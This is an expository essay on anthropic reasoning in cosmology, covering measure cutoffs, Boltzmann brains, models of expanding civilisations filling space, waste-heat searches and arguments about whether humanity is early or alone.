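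Guth applies this to the question of whether the visible universe contains any civilisation more advanced than ours. Let *t*_min be the shortest time in which a pocket can produce a civilisation at our level. We exist, so our pocket is at least that old. If it contained a civilisation one second ahead of us, it would be at least *t*_min plus one second old. But pockets one second younger outnumber pockets that old by a factor of e^(10³⁷), so there is almost certainly no civilisation in the visible universe even a second ahead of us.

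Guth remarks that this might explain why searches for alien signals have found nothing, but thinks it more plausible that the counting rule is wrong. The conclusion that we are first comes entirely from the choice of cutoff. It doesn't depend on any facts about planets, biology or telescopes, and would be the same if life arose around every star.

Cosmologists dropped the proper time cutoff because it also makes predictions that conflict with observation. It favours younger universes, which are hotter. *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox* (2011) reports Tegmark's calculation that, under this cutoff, the chance of measuring a background temperature below 3 kelvin, as astronomers do, is 10^(−10⁵⁶). The scale factor cutoff has the same bias in principle, but it builds up over billions of years instead of 10⁻³⁷ seconds, so it is far too weak to show up in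 such a measurement.

### A chance that time ends

Bousso and colleagues found a stranger consequence, which applies to every cutoff of this kind. If everyone is born just before their watch shows 1 o'clock and dies just after it shows 2, any cutoff will interrupt some lives between those times, so the part of spacetime we keep contains more sightings of 1 o'clock than of 2 o'clock. If probabilities are just the frequencies in that part, then someone who sees 1 o'clock has some chance of never reaching 2, although nothing in local physics would stop them. Moving the cutoff later doesn't remove this chance, because the population keeps growing and the fraction of interrupted lives settles at a constant value above zero.

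One calculation gives a 50% chance that time will end for us within 3.7 billion years under the causal patch cutoff, and within 3.3 billion years under the scale factor cutoff. Under the proper time cutoff, time would almost certainly end within the next second, which again shows that this cutoff is wrong.

The obvious objection is that the interrupted lives are an artefact of the cutoff, just as some lives are incomplete in a census because the people are still alive when it is taken. Bousso and colleagues reply that a census samples a population that is well defined without the census. Eternal inflation has no well-defined frequencies until one imposes a cutoff, so there is no larger population to compare the sample with.

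They also argue that an end of time would resolve a puzzle from Guth and Vitaly Vanchurin. Suppose that the number of people going to sleep doubles every hour, and that a fair coin sets each person's alarm for one second or three hours. Among all those who have woken before a given cutoff, short sleepers outnumber long sleepers by 8 to 1, since the long sleepers had to go to bed three doublings earlier. You should therefore be 50% confident of a short sleep when you go to bed and 89% confident when you wake, even though you seem to have learned nothing. If time can end, you do learn something by waking, because some of the long sleepers never wake.

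*Lectures on Naturalness, String Landscape and Multiverse* (2020) presents the same puzzle as an argument against all geometric cutoffs, which seems the more reasonable conclusion. The prediction requires that inflation is eternal, that a purely geometric rule determines which part of spacetime counts, and that probabilities are frequencies within that part. The geometric rule has the least independent support of the three. But giving it up would also mean losing an explanation of when we live. The causal patch predicts that observers should live at about the time when dark energy starts to dominate the expansion, as we do, and it makes this prediction only because it excludes later observers.

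### Boltzmann brains

An endless future poses a problem even without a multiverse, because it may contain observers who never evolved. In the 1890s the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that our part of the universe might be a chance fluctuation in a cosmos that is otherwise in equilibrium, the state of greatest disorder. But small fluctuations are far more common than large ones, so a brain is much more likely to form by itself than together with a galaxy. An observer that forms by chance in this way, with false memories, is called a *Boltzmann brain*.

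Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, estimates how many Boltzmann brains there would be. If dark energy stays constant, space will eventually be almost empty, but quantum effects will keep it at a temperature of about 10⁻³³ electronvolts. The chance of a fluctuation that lowers the entropy by Δ*S* is proportional to e^(−Δ*S*). For an object of mass *M* at temperature *T*, Δ*S* is about *M*/*T* when both are in units of energy. A working brain needs perhaps 6 × 10²³ protons and neutrons, so Δ*S* is about 10⁶⁶.

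| Lifetime of a region the size of the observable universe | Ordinary observers | Boltzmann brains |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ seconds, about its present age | 10¹¹ to 10¹²⁴ | Practically none |
| e^(10¹²²) seconds | 10¹¹ to 10¹²⁴ | About e^(10¹²²) |

Brains form at a rate of e^(−10⁶⁶), which is so small that it makes no difference whether we state it per second or per billion years. But the longer lifetime exceeds the expected wait for a brain by such a large factor that the details of what counts as a brain hardly matter.

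Many cosmologists argue that if a theory implies that nearly all observers are Boltzmann brains, it must be false, because we aren't. Carroll thinks our data can't establish that we aren't. Some fluctuations produce a person in an office, with a telescope and a record of the microwave background, and under such a theory nearly all observers with exactly our data would still be fluctuations. Checking the telescope again doesn't help, because vast numbers of fluctuations would also seem to remember having just checked. Someone who accepts the self-indication assumption can't use the cosmologists' simple argument, since the extra weight for theories with more observers cancels the penalty for having a small proportion of ordinary ones.

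Carroll argues that such a theory is *cognitively unstable*. If I am probably a fluctuation, my knowledge of physics probably fluctuated into my head, including the physics that led me to expect Boltzmann brains. The theory might be true, but nobody could have good reason to believe it. Carroll therefore recommends giving any such theory a prior of zero or very close to it.

Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, replies that no special principle is needed. Most Boltzmann brains would have jumbled experiences, so an observation as orderly as ours would be very unlikely if they dominated. By Bayes' rule, our observation is therefore evidence against any theory on which they do. This reply is simpler, but it treats us as a random draw from all observers, including Boltzmann brains, which Hartle and Srednicki reject. Carroll's argument uses only the observers who share our data.

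Constant dark energy might not produce any brains. Carroll, Kimberly Boddy and Jason Pollack have argued that empty space settles into a quantum state that never changes, so no brain ever forms in it. Their argument depends on how one interprets quantum mechanics. It may also fail if our universe has only finitely many possible quantum states, because such a system never settles down completely and eventually returns close to every state it has been in. *Matrix Multiverses Meet Multiple Mythologies* (2026) holds that the evidence still points to a future dominated by constant dark energy, and two of its authors had earlier proposed that such a future implies a finite number of states. Brains would also not form if our kind of space decayed first. Bubbles of a new kind of space would then have to appear so often that they might destroy everything within a time comparable to the universe's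 present age, though the chance of one reaching Earth in a given century would be only about 10⁻⁸.

Hints that dark energy is weakening don't remove the problem either. Shimon (2025), in *Disentangling the Cosmic/Comoving Duality*, notes that even if dark energy decayed away, quantum uncertainty would still occasionally produce a brain in the empty space left behind, with endless time to do so.

Cosmologists still use Boltzmann brains to test their models. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026) proposes an endlessly repeating universe and limits the length of each cycle by requiring ordinary observers to outnumber Boltzmann brains. In *Disentangling Boltzmann Brains, the Time-Asymmetry of Memory, and the Second Law*, Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025) question the foundations of the debate by showing that the arguments for and against trusting our memories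 both rest on an arbitrary choice of one moment from which to reason. The argument that our memories are false starts from the universe's entropy now, while the argument that they are reliable starts from low entropy at the Big Bang. If they are right, we cannot establish from physics alone that we are not fluctuations, which fits Carroll's decision to settle the matter with a prior.

### Densities

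People who estimate the number of civilisations usually avoid these problems by working within a single space with the same physics everywhere. They count civilisations per unit of *comoving volume*, which expands with the universe and so keeps the same galaxies inside it.

Suppose a comoving volume the size of the reachable universe produces, on average, three civilisations in the first 14 billion years after the Big Bang and nine later. In a sphere containing a million such volumes, about 3 million of 12 million civilisations are early. As the sphere grows, the early fraction settles at 25%, wherever we put the centre. The density method chooses places by their position, regardless of what is in them, so we can't change this fraction by gathering early civilisations from far away, as in the reordered list of whole numbers.

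The method assumes that matter is evenly spread on large scales and that distant regions are independent enough for averages to converge. It also assumes that everyone measures time from the Big Bang, and that each comoving volume produces a finite number of observers over its whole history. Boltzmann brains violate this last assumption. Shimon calls a fixed comoving volume the customary choice and shows that the number of brains in it is still infinite, because its physical size grows without end and each period adds more brains than the one before. Anyone who uses densities must therefore count only up to some finite time, leave such brains out, or assume that they never form.

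Shimon suggests avoiding this problem by redescribing the expanding universe as a static one in which every particle's mass grows. In Shimon's calculation, heavier brains are so much harder to produce that ordinary observers outnumber them. But Shimon also says that no experiment could distinguish the two descriptions. The number of brains that form should not depend on which description we use, so it is more likely that one of the calculations is wrong than that the problem is solved.

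Densities stop working when regions have different physics. If two pockets have different constants and have expanded at different rates, nothing determines how much of one we should compare with a given amount of the other, so the measure problem returns. Tomberg and Dimopoulos note that the problem is milder when all regions end up with the same physics. Densities are therefore reasonable for asking how common or how early civilisations are in space like ours, but not for asking whether our value of dark energy is typical of the multiverse. Even in space like ours, using densities is a choice of measure, because it gives a civilisation a trillion years from now the same weight as one today.

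### Weighting observers by simplicity

Another approach, *UDASSA* (short for "universal distribution" plus "absolute self-selection assumption"), keeps every observer but gives them unequal weights. If the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an observer's experience is *L* bits long, the observer has a weight of about 2^(−*L*). One part of the program specifies the laws and starting conditions of a universe, and the rest specifies where in that universe to find the observer. If no complete program is the beginning of another, these weights have a finite total even for infinitely many observers, so every fraction has a value and no cutoff is necessary.

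If we locate observers by their coordinates, it takes about log₂ *N* bits to pick out one of *N* unremarkable places, so each place has a weight of about 1/*N*. A theory therefore gains almost nothing by predicting a larger universe of the same density, because the lower weight of each observer roughly cancels the increase in their number. *Crowded* still beats *Sparse* by about a million to 1, because a million times as many places contain a civilisation. This weighting avoids the first version of the presumptuous philosopher, but not the second.

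Boltzmann brains lose their advantage for the same reason. A future twice as long contains twice as many brains, but each takes one more bit to locate and so has half the weight. Their total weight remains tiny because they are so sparse.

Related work uses the same mathematics to predict experiences directly. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, debate a theory of Müller's in which an observer is a pattern of data, and the most likely next patterns are those that continue it most simply. An ordinary next minute continues a life like ours more simply than sudden disintegration in empty space does, so on this theory we should expect the ordinary minute however many Boltzmann brains there are. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) concludes that cosmologists have no reason to reject a model for containing too many brains. If so, Carroll's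 test and the limit on cyclic universes both fail.

McQueen objects that a brain floating in space would probably carry some trace of its surroundings, for instance in the outer layers of its cortex. Disintegration would then be the natural continuation of its pattern, and we can't be sure that our own pattern lacks such a trace. McQueen considers it ad hoc to define the pattern so that it excludes these traces.

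The main objection to UDASSA is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. The lengths in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them, but that number can be large. A difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million, enough to cancel the advantage of *Crowded* over *Sparse*. Müller addresses this by accepting only statistical claims that hold in every language, but the resulting theory gives few definite numbers. The case against Boltzmann brains depends less on the choice of language, because locating one by its coordinates takes on the order of 10⁶⁶ bits, and no reasonable language would offset that many.

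## Modelling how expanding civilisations fill space

A civilisation that expands at a sizeable fraction of light speed could occupy millions of galaxies, so a few of them could fill most of space even if civilisations are extremely rare. A short calculation shows how rare they would have to be for space to stay mostly empty. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson 2014) adapts this calculation from the physics of phase transitions in the early universe, in which bubbles of a new state appear at random and grow until they merge, as steam bubbles do in boiling water.

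### The filling equation

Suppose that expanding civilisations start at random in galaxies scattered evenly through space, and that each spreads outwards as a sphere at the same speed. Let *X* be the expected number of starts that could have reached a given galaxy by now. If starts are independent, the chance that there were none is e^(−*X*). This is true for every galaxy, so e^(−*X*) is also the fraction of galaxies that are still empty.

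If space did not expand, *X* would depend on four quantities:

- λ, the rate at which expanding civilisations start, per galaxy per billion years
- *n*, the number of galaxies per cubic billion light years
- *u*, the speed of spread as a fraction of light speed
- *T*, the time in billions of years since starts first became possible

A civilisation that started *s* billion years ago has spread a distance *us*. It could have reached the chosen galaxy only if it began within a sphere of volume (4π/3)*u*³*s*³, which contains *n* times that many galaxies. Multiplying by λ and adding up over every *s* from 0 to *T* gives (π/3)*n*λ*u*³*T*⁴. The chosen galaxy may also have produced an expanding civilisation of its own, which adds λ*T*. So:

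*X* = λ*T* + (π/3) *n* λ *u*³ *T*⁴

Spheres will often overlap, but this causes no error, because a galaxy is equally full whether one front or several could have reached it. Colonies that send out their own fronts don't need to be counted separately either, because fronts moving at the same speed can't get ahead of the sphere they belong to.

If there are 290,000 galaxies per cubic billion light years and civilisations expand at a tenth of light speed, then over 9.25 billion years the first term is 9.25λ and the second is about 2.2 million λ. Spreading therefore multiplies the effect of each start more than 200,000 times. Half of space is full when *X* reaches ln 2, or about 0.69, which happens if about 1 galaxy in 340,000 has launched an expanding civilisation.

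In the real universe, galaxies used to be closer together, so a front passed more of them per billion years than it does now. Allowing for this lowers the requirement in the example to about 1 galaxy in a million. It also changes how *X* grows. If starts had been possible from the beginning and matter had always dominated the expansion, the second term would grow as the square of time instead of the fourth power. Because constant dark energy limits how far anything can travel, the second term eventually approaches a ceiling, and regions that no front can reach will stay empty unless a civilisation starts there.

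### Olson's model and Kipping's

Olson ties the rate at which expanding civilisations appear to the formation of Earth-like planets, and allows 4.5 billion years for intelligence to evolve. In his baseline case, civilisations expand at half the speed of light and visibly transform the matter they reach 100 million years after their first probes pass. On average, one appears every billion years in each cube of space about 4.6 billion light years across, which holds some 29 million galaxies. Even at that rate, about 88% of the universe would be full today. Olson chose the baseline figures for convenience and doesn't present them as likely.

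In this model, a very early civilisation ends up with several hundred times the volume of one that starts today. A civilisation that starts today would still get, on average, about 300 times the volume of the Virgo supercluster.

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping 2026) reduces the model to three parameters: the rate at which expanding civilisations start, the speed at which they expand, and the earliest time at which they can start. The title refers to Michael Hart and Frank Tipler, who argued decades ago that if anyone in our galaxy had launched self-copying probes, the probes would have reached us. Kipping assumes only that a filled region stops producing observers, and assumes nothing about how it looks from outside.

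The star Kepler-444 has small planets and is about 11 billion years old, so rocky planets existed by 2.8 billion years after the Big Bang. Adding the 4.5 billion years that Earth took to produce a technological species gives a cautious estimate that civilisations could start expanding 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang. Kipping also considers a start at 4.5 billion years, which allows for planets that formed almost immediately. If civilisations expand at a tenth of light speed, half the universe is full today if about 1 galaxy in 240,000 has launched one since the later date, or 1 in a million since the earlier date. Near light speed, the figure for the earlier date falls to 1 galaxy in a billion, or one start per 10²⁰ stars.

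### Why filling is abrupt

Because the empty fraction falls exponentially with *X*, space goes from almost empty to almost full over a fairly narrow range of rates.

| Rate of starts, relative to the rate that half-fills space today | Fraction filled today |
|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.7% |
| 1/10 | 7% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | All but about 1 part in 10³⁰ |

As with Kipping and Lewis's occupied sites, the filled fraction is unlikely to be intermediate. If credence is spread evenly over 20 orders of magnitude around the half-filling rate, the chance that the filled fraction lies between 1% and 99% is about 13%.

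Space also fills abruptly, because older spheres keep growing while new ones appear. In a static universe, if half of space is full at time T, only 4% is full at T/2 and 99.998% is full at 2T. The expansion of the universe makes the change more gradual, but most of it still happens within a few billion years.

Only empty regions produce observers, so what we can infer about the rate from our own empty surroundings depends on the rule we use to learn from the fact that we exist. Olson later applied the self-indication assumption to a model of this kind.

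### Whether anyone could cross between galaxies

All this matters only if intergalactic travel is possible. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that it would take few resources for any civilisation able to use most of its star's output. They propose sending small machines that build copies of themselves from local material on arrival. Their design weighs 30 grams, based on the acorn, which weighs about a gram and can build an oak. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, taken from a conservative 1980 design.

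The energy would come from a *Dyson sphere*, a swarm of solar collectors around a star. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that automated mining could turn Mercury into such a swarm in about 31 years, because each batch of collectors would power the mining for the next. Electromagnetic launchers would then fire probes directly at every reachable galaxy. The probes would carry rockets only for slowing down.

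| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed (fraction of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Galaxies targeted | Time to collect the energy | The same with 500-tonne machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5 | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 0.8 | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 0.99 | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

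The same equations, run backwards in time, give the number of galaxies that could have sent probes here. Probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have come from 2.6 million galaxies. For probes launched five billion years ago at 99% of the speed of light, the number is 388 million.

The figures in the table depend heavily on assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency, which Armstrong and Sandberg name as the weakest points. If fission fuel delivered half the energy they assume, each probe would have to be about 300 times heavier. At 99% of light speed, hitting a grain of about a billionth of a gram would release about as much energy as a grenade, so they assume 40 probes are sent to each galaxy. The number needed grows exponentially with the density of dust, and ten times as much dust would raise it to nearly 10¹⁵ for the furthest galaxies. Splitting the journey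 into ten shorter hops would bring it back down to about 30 per hop.

Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast, so cosmic expansion gradually slows them relative to the galaxies they pass. Probes launched at half of light speed can get about 4 billion light years away. The filling models of Olson and Kipping instead assume that the front keeps its speed. At half of light speed, such a front would get about twice as far and fill about nine times the volume. Maintaining that speed would require either engines that run for billions of years or new launches from galaxies along the way.

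### Reasons why space might stay empty

Self-replicating probes might stop spreading if copying errors build up or if probes evolve to prey on one another. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) answers that a population keeps expanding as long as probes copy themselves faster than they fail, that error-free copying would prevent the build-up, and that predators and prey typically go through cycles of boom and decline instead of dying out. These replies assume that engineers can make copying reliable enough over millions of years, which nobody has tried.

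Expansion may also leave gaps. In Geoffrey Landis's *percolation* model, colonies can send settlers only a limited distance, and some never found colonies of their own. If too few do, the spread dies out, and even above that threshold it can leave large regions untouched. This is a good objection to models of spreading from star to star, but a weaker one to Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme, in which the original civilisation sends machines directly to every galaxy and needs only two or three generations of them to reach every star. Kipping adds that machines can stop at a wider range of places than living settlers can.

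The most common doubt is that advanced civilisations may not want to expand. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that *every* civilisation would have to abstain, and so would every group within it capable of a launch. Some groups might want to escape a dominant power, and others might expand only to stop rivals from getting there first.

The strength of this reply depends on how many civilisations there are. Suppose each has a 90% chance of abstaining from expansion, independently of the rest. With ten civilisations in range, there is a 35% chance that all of them abstain, but with a thousand the chance is about 10⁻⁴⁶. So lack of motive could easily explain an empty region if civilisations are rare, but explains it poorly if they are common. The calculation would fail if they all abstained for the same reason, such as a limit on what any technology can do. In the filling equation, reluctance merely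 lowers λ. If 1% of civilisations expand, a threshold of one start per million galaxies means one civilisation per 10,000 galaxies.

### What searches have found

Any civilisation that uses a large share of its galaxy's starlight must release that energy as heat, which should show up as infrared light. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015) reports that no galaxy in a survey of about 100,000 objects had more than 85% of its starlight converted in this way.

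Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, set a much lower limit using 19,617 galaxies. They conclude that at most 0.016% of nearby galaxies could be turning 21% or more of a Milky Way's starlight into heat at about room temperature. They get this figure by dividing 3 by the number of galaxies whose infrared light is too faint for that much waste heat, about 18,600, which is the usual way to get a 95% limit when a search finds nothing. The limit is too strong, because a galaxy giving off that much heat would be too bright to be counted, so this search could not have found one. The data do establish that about 95% of the galaxies don't give off that much heat, and the rest may well just be dusty.

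Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, examined only 129 galaxies but modelled the stars, dust and central black hole of each one to look for unexplained heat. They found none. They also added artificial signals to the data to test what they could detect. Elliptical galaxies contain little dust, and in half of them they could detect a civilisation using 4% to 5% of the starlight, but in spirals it had to use about 20%. They conclude that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have a civilisation using a quarter of their starlight, which is a weaker limit than Huang and colleagues' but much better founded.

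Neither survey is a strong test of the filling models. Expanding civilisations fill whole regions, so neighbouring galaxies tend to be filled or empty together, and surveying thousands of them is closer to one independent test than to thousands. Half of Huang and colleagues' galaxies lie within about 280 million light years. If one expanding civilisation starts per million galaxies, the nearest starting point would typically be about 800 million light years away, and further still for anyone in a region that is still empty. Olson therefore expects that finding an expanding civilisation would take specialised searches well beyond our own supercluster.

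### Quiet expansion

A civilisation could expand without producing enough heat for any waste-heat survey to detect. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that once AI can run industry in space without supplies from home, a civilisation would have good reason to send small archives and observatories to other stars as backups, but little reason to enclose stars. A 10-kilogram probe at 1% of light speed carries about as much energy as a one-gigawatt power station produces in half a day. Launching one a year would cover the 10,000 or so nearest star systems in 10,000 years, and if each probe built two or three more, they could spread across the galaxy in roughly 10 million years.

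Ivliev nevertheless concludes, prematurely, that no old civilisation with this ability arose near enough to reach us, because we see no probes here either. Vidal and colleagues point out that hardly anyone has searched systematically for probes, even though a civilisation travelling at a tenth of light speed could have crossed the galaxy 4,500 times since Earth formed. Ivliev suggests looking for small, inactive objects on the Moon, on asteroids and in stable orbits.

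Ivliev argues that civilisations wouldn't all stay at home, because their values would differ. But then they should also differ about staying quiet, and a single conspicuous civilisation would give itself away. Quiet expansion therefore explains an empty-looking sky best if very few civilisations expand, or if the first to arrive stops later ones from building anything large. Armstrong and Sandberg think it could do so. In Kipping's model, our existence shows that our galaxy is unoccupied, but this doesn't follow if quiet probes leave living planets alone.

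### Speed, start time and visibility

The second term of *X* depends on λ*u*³, so a tenfold increase in speed makes up for a thousandfold decrease in the rate at which expanding civilisations start. Extending Kipping's thresholds in this way gives the share of galaxies that must have produced an expanding civilisation for half the universe to be full today.

| Speed (fraction of light speed) | Starts possible from 7.3 billion years | Starts possible from 4.5 billion years |
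|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 240 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 240,000 | 1 in a million |
| 0.5 | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 125 million |
| Nearly 1 | 1 in 240 million | 1 in a billion |

Start time matters more than these columns show, because both allow more than six billion years for spreading. If no civilisation could start spreading until a billion years ago, then at a tenth of light speed about 1 galaxy in 450 would need to have launched one. Evidence that civilisations everywhere had to wait, for example for oxygen to build up, would therefore help considerably to explain an empty universe.

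The faster a civilisation expands, the less warning we would have. If it starts a billion light years away and spreads at half of light speed, its light gives about a billion years' warning, ignoring cosmic expansion. At 99% of light speed, the warning is 10 million years. Olson also models fronts that move at 94% of light speed, with visible changes following 800 million years after the probes pass. Space stretches during the delay, so for a long time the visible changes spread outwards faster than light, although no object or signal does. In that case 98.8% of the universe would be full today, but observers could see this from only 2.5% of the space that was still empty. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) also finds that expanding civilisations could exist without being observable from here. Seeing nobody is therefore good evidence against slow, conspicuous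 expansion, but hardly any evidence against expansion that is quiet or close to the speed of light.

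## Working out whether one is first

Under *Crowded*, an average of one civilisation arises in each region the size of the reachable universe. Under *Sparse*, one arises per million regions. Suppose that a civilisation wants to know whether it was the first to arise in its own region. The number of others that ever arise there follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for a count of independent events, with mean *m*. If there are *K* others and every order of arrival is equally likely, the chance of having come first is 1/(*K* + 1). Averaging over *K* gives:

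P(first to arise) = (1 − e^(−*m*)) ÷ *m*

The chance of being first is 0.63 under Crowded and almost exactly 1 under Sparse. In a world of 10¹² regions, SSA leaves the two hypotheses at even odds, so the overall chance is 0.82. SIA makes Crowded almost certain, so the overall chance is 0.63.

These answers are close only because both hypotheses have few civilisations per region. If we added a hypothesis with 100 per region, the chance of being first under it would be 1%, and SIA would favour it over Crowded by 100 to 1.

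### What an empty sky adds

We see no expanding civilisations. Suppose that any civilisation that arose before us in our region had a chance *f* of expanding in a way that we would have noticed, or that would have stopped us from arising. The chance that none did so is (1 − e^(−*fm*)) ÷ *fm*. If we were first, the sky is bound to be empty, so Bayes' rule gives:

P(first to arise, given an empty sky) = *f* × (1 − e^(−*m*)) ÷ (1 − e^(−*fm*))

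If *f* is 0.5, the chance of being first given an empty sky is 0.80 under Crowded. The empty sky is also mild evidence for Sparse, since it had a 79% chance under Crowded and was practically certain under Sparse. Together, these raise the overall chance of being first from 0.82 to 0.91 under SSA, and from 0.63 to 0.80 under SIA. If *f* is only 0.1, the chances rise only to 0.84 and 0.66, because most earlier civilisations would have gone unnoticed anyway.

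An empty sky thus makes it more likely that we were first, but only to a limited extent. As *m* grows, the formula tends to *f*. If thousands of civilisations arise in each region and 2.5% of them expand, about 40 on average will see an empty sky, and only one of those was the first to arise. In such a region, we would probably have come after several civilisations that never expanded. To get a better estimate, we need evidence about *m* and *f*.

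### The argument from our date

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, look for evidence of whether humanity is first in when it arose. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them roughly two thousand times as long. If their planets stay habitable throughout, most of the universe's habitable time is still to come. The imbalance is much greater if life must pass through several very unlikely "hard steps" to produce a civilisation. With six such steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance of producing one.

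Hanson and colleagues combine this power law with estimates of when stars form and how long planets stay habitable. With six hard steps, humanity is among the earliest 11% of civilisations even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years. If some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, two hard steps are enough to put humanity in the earliest 1%, even if small stars are much less likely than large ones to have suitable planets.

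The proposed explanation is that civilisations have a deadline for arising. If expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, no civilisation can arise independently in the far future, so our date is quite ordinary among those that do arise. The model has three parameters.

| Parameter | Evidence used | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Power *n*, roughly the number of hard steps | Gaps in Earth's history | About 6, plausibly 3 to 12 |
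| Timescale on which expanding civilisations appear | Our date, assuming we are equally likely to hold any rank among their starting dates | Within roughly a factor of two |
| Speed of expansion | No alien-controlled regions in our sky | More than half of light speed |

The estimate of the power relies on hard steps being evenly spaced on average. It comes to about 4 steps when based on the 1.1 billion years that complex life has left, but about 12 when based on the 0.4 billion years before life appeared.

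The speed estimate relies on a selection effect. In the model, other civilisations already occupy a third to a half of space when the average expanding civilisation starts to expand. If expansion were slow, most newcomers would see alien regions that look much wider than the full Moon. If expansion is close to light speed, a region near enough for us to see would usually have reached us already, and we would not exist to observe it.

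On these estimates, expanding civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe. Each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Some versions of the model fit our empty sky less well than others. With six steps and expansion at half the speed of light, at least three-quarters of expanding civilisations would see another as soon as they set out.

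The model also implies that, if quiet civilisations each last a million years, we should expect at least one other to have ever existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 go on to expand. We should expect one to exist there now only if fewer than one in 10 million do. Anyone who expects to find neighbours should therefore think humanity is unlikely to expand.

### Whether our date is typical

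One might object that humanity has not expanded, so our date is not a sample of the dates at which civilisations do. Hanson and colleagues reply that the date at which we could start to expand is informative even if we never do, just as someone on an unfamiliar planet can estimate its gravity from how high they could probably jump, without jumping. This answers the objection, but it does not show that we are equally likely to have any rank. That claim comes from applying SSA, and the result depends on the reference class.

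Center on Long-Term Risk argues that Hanson and colleagues use two different reference classes. They in effect compare us with civilisations on planets that stay habitable for about 5 billion years when they estimate the number of hard steps from Earth's history, but with civilisations on all planets when they argue that we are early. Among civilisations on the shorter-lived planets, we are not especially early, because star formation will tail off and nearly all of them will arise within about 50 billion years. Among civilisations on all planets, if long-lived planets are habitable, the time at which we arose is evidence for very few hard steps, since many steps would put almost all civilisations on the long-lived planets.

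So someone who keeps to the wide class can explain our date as ordinary by supposing that there are few hard steps, that long-lived planets are unsuitable, or that there is a deadline. The date alone therefore can't establish a deadline, though I don't think this refutes one. Which explanation to prefer depends on how plausible each was beforehand.

Hanson and colleagues argue against ruling out long-lived planets. Planets of small stars face problems such as flares and a permanent day side, but these exclude advanced life only if it must evolve roughly as it did on Earth. Ocean worlds, which seem to be common, would avoid most of these problems. A deadline, by contrast, applies however life evolves. This is a good reason not to dismiss small stars, but it does not show that their planets produce civilisations.

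The puzzle also largely disappears under the scale factor and causal patch cutoffs, which give civilisations in the far future almost no weight.

### The same data under both rules

The Center on Long-Term Risk rebuilt the model with explicit priors to compare the rival explanations. Besides the chance of passing any one-off obstacles, the main unknowns are as follows.

| Unknown | Prior |
|---|---|
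| Number of hard steps | Up to 20, with small numbers more likely |
| Typical time for a hard step | 1 to 10²⁰ billion years, spread evenly over orders of magnitude |
| Total time for easier steps | 0.1 to 4.5 billion years |
| Longest time any planet stays habitable | 5 to 20,000 billion years, with short times more likely |
| Habitability of the early universe relative to today | 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.99 |
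| Share of civilisations that expand | 1% to 100% |
| Speed of expansion | 1% to 100% of light speed, with a median of half |

The evidence is that we see no expanding civilisation, and that we arose 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang on a planet that has been habitable for about 4.5 billion years and will stay habitable for about 1 billion more. Under SSA, the reference class is all civilisations that have not expanded.

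The report uses three priors for the number of hard steps, and gives the resulting credence that we are alone in the observable universe.

| Prior | SIA | SSA |
|---|---|---|
| Bullish (fewer hard steps) | Under 0.1% | 64% |
| Balanced | Under 0.1% | 85% |
| Bearish (more hard steps) | Under 0.1% | 92% |

Under SIA, it is almost certain that many expanding civilisations will arise within our future reach. Much of the SSA result comes from the balanced prior, which gives about a 50% chance that fewer than one civilisation arises per observable universe. The prior gives another 26% to worlds where light from expanding civilisations has already reached everywhere, so nobody could have our evidence. Ruling those worlds out raises the 50% to about 68%. The rest of the increase comes from favouring worlds where our date and planet are typical, mostly those where long-lived planets are unsuitable.

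If long-lived planets can support advanced life, that explanation fails and a deadline becomes a more attractive one. The report concludes that someone certain of this should expect expanding civilisations in our future, but its figures are less decisive. With evenly spread priors and some planets habitable for at least 30 billion years, SSA still gives a 59% chance that we are alone. The chance falls to 40% if we count as evidence only that we are not inside an alien-controlled region, which is safer if expansion might be hard to see.

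In another test, the prior gave only a 0.3% chance that no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years. SSA raised this to 55%, increasing the odds about 400-fold. Under SSA, then, whether we are alone depends largely on how long planets around small stars stay habitable.

### Why we do not orbit a red dwarf

Red dwarfs, the smallest and longest-lived stars, make up about three-quarters of all stars and often have rocky planets at distances suitable for life. *Solar Hegemony* (Kipping, 2025) tries to explain together why we orbit a yellow star and why we arrived so early in the universe's history. It simulates the births and deaths of a million stars, allows at least 3 billion years for observers to evolve, and compares explanations by how well they predict both facts.

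Kipping finds that luck explains when and where we exist about 1,600 times worse than the hypothesis that stars below some minimum mass never produce observers. If planets also stop being suitable after 10 billion years, that minimum is at least 0.34 times the Sun's mass with 95% confidence, which excludes about two-thirds of stars. A limit on how long planets stay suitable, by itself, does 33 times worse than a minimum mass because it explains when we exist but not why we orbit a star like the Sun.

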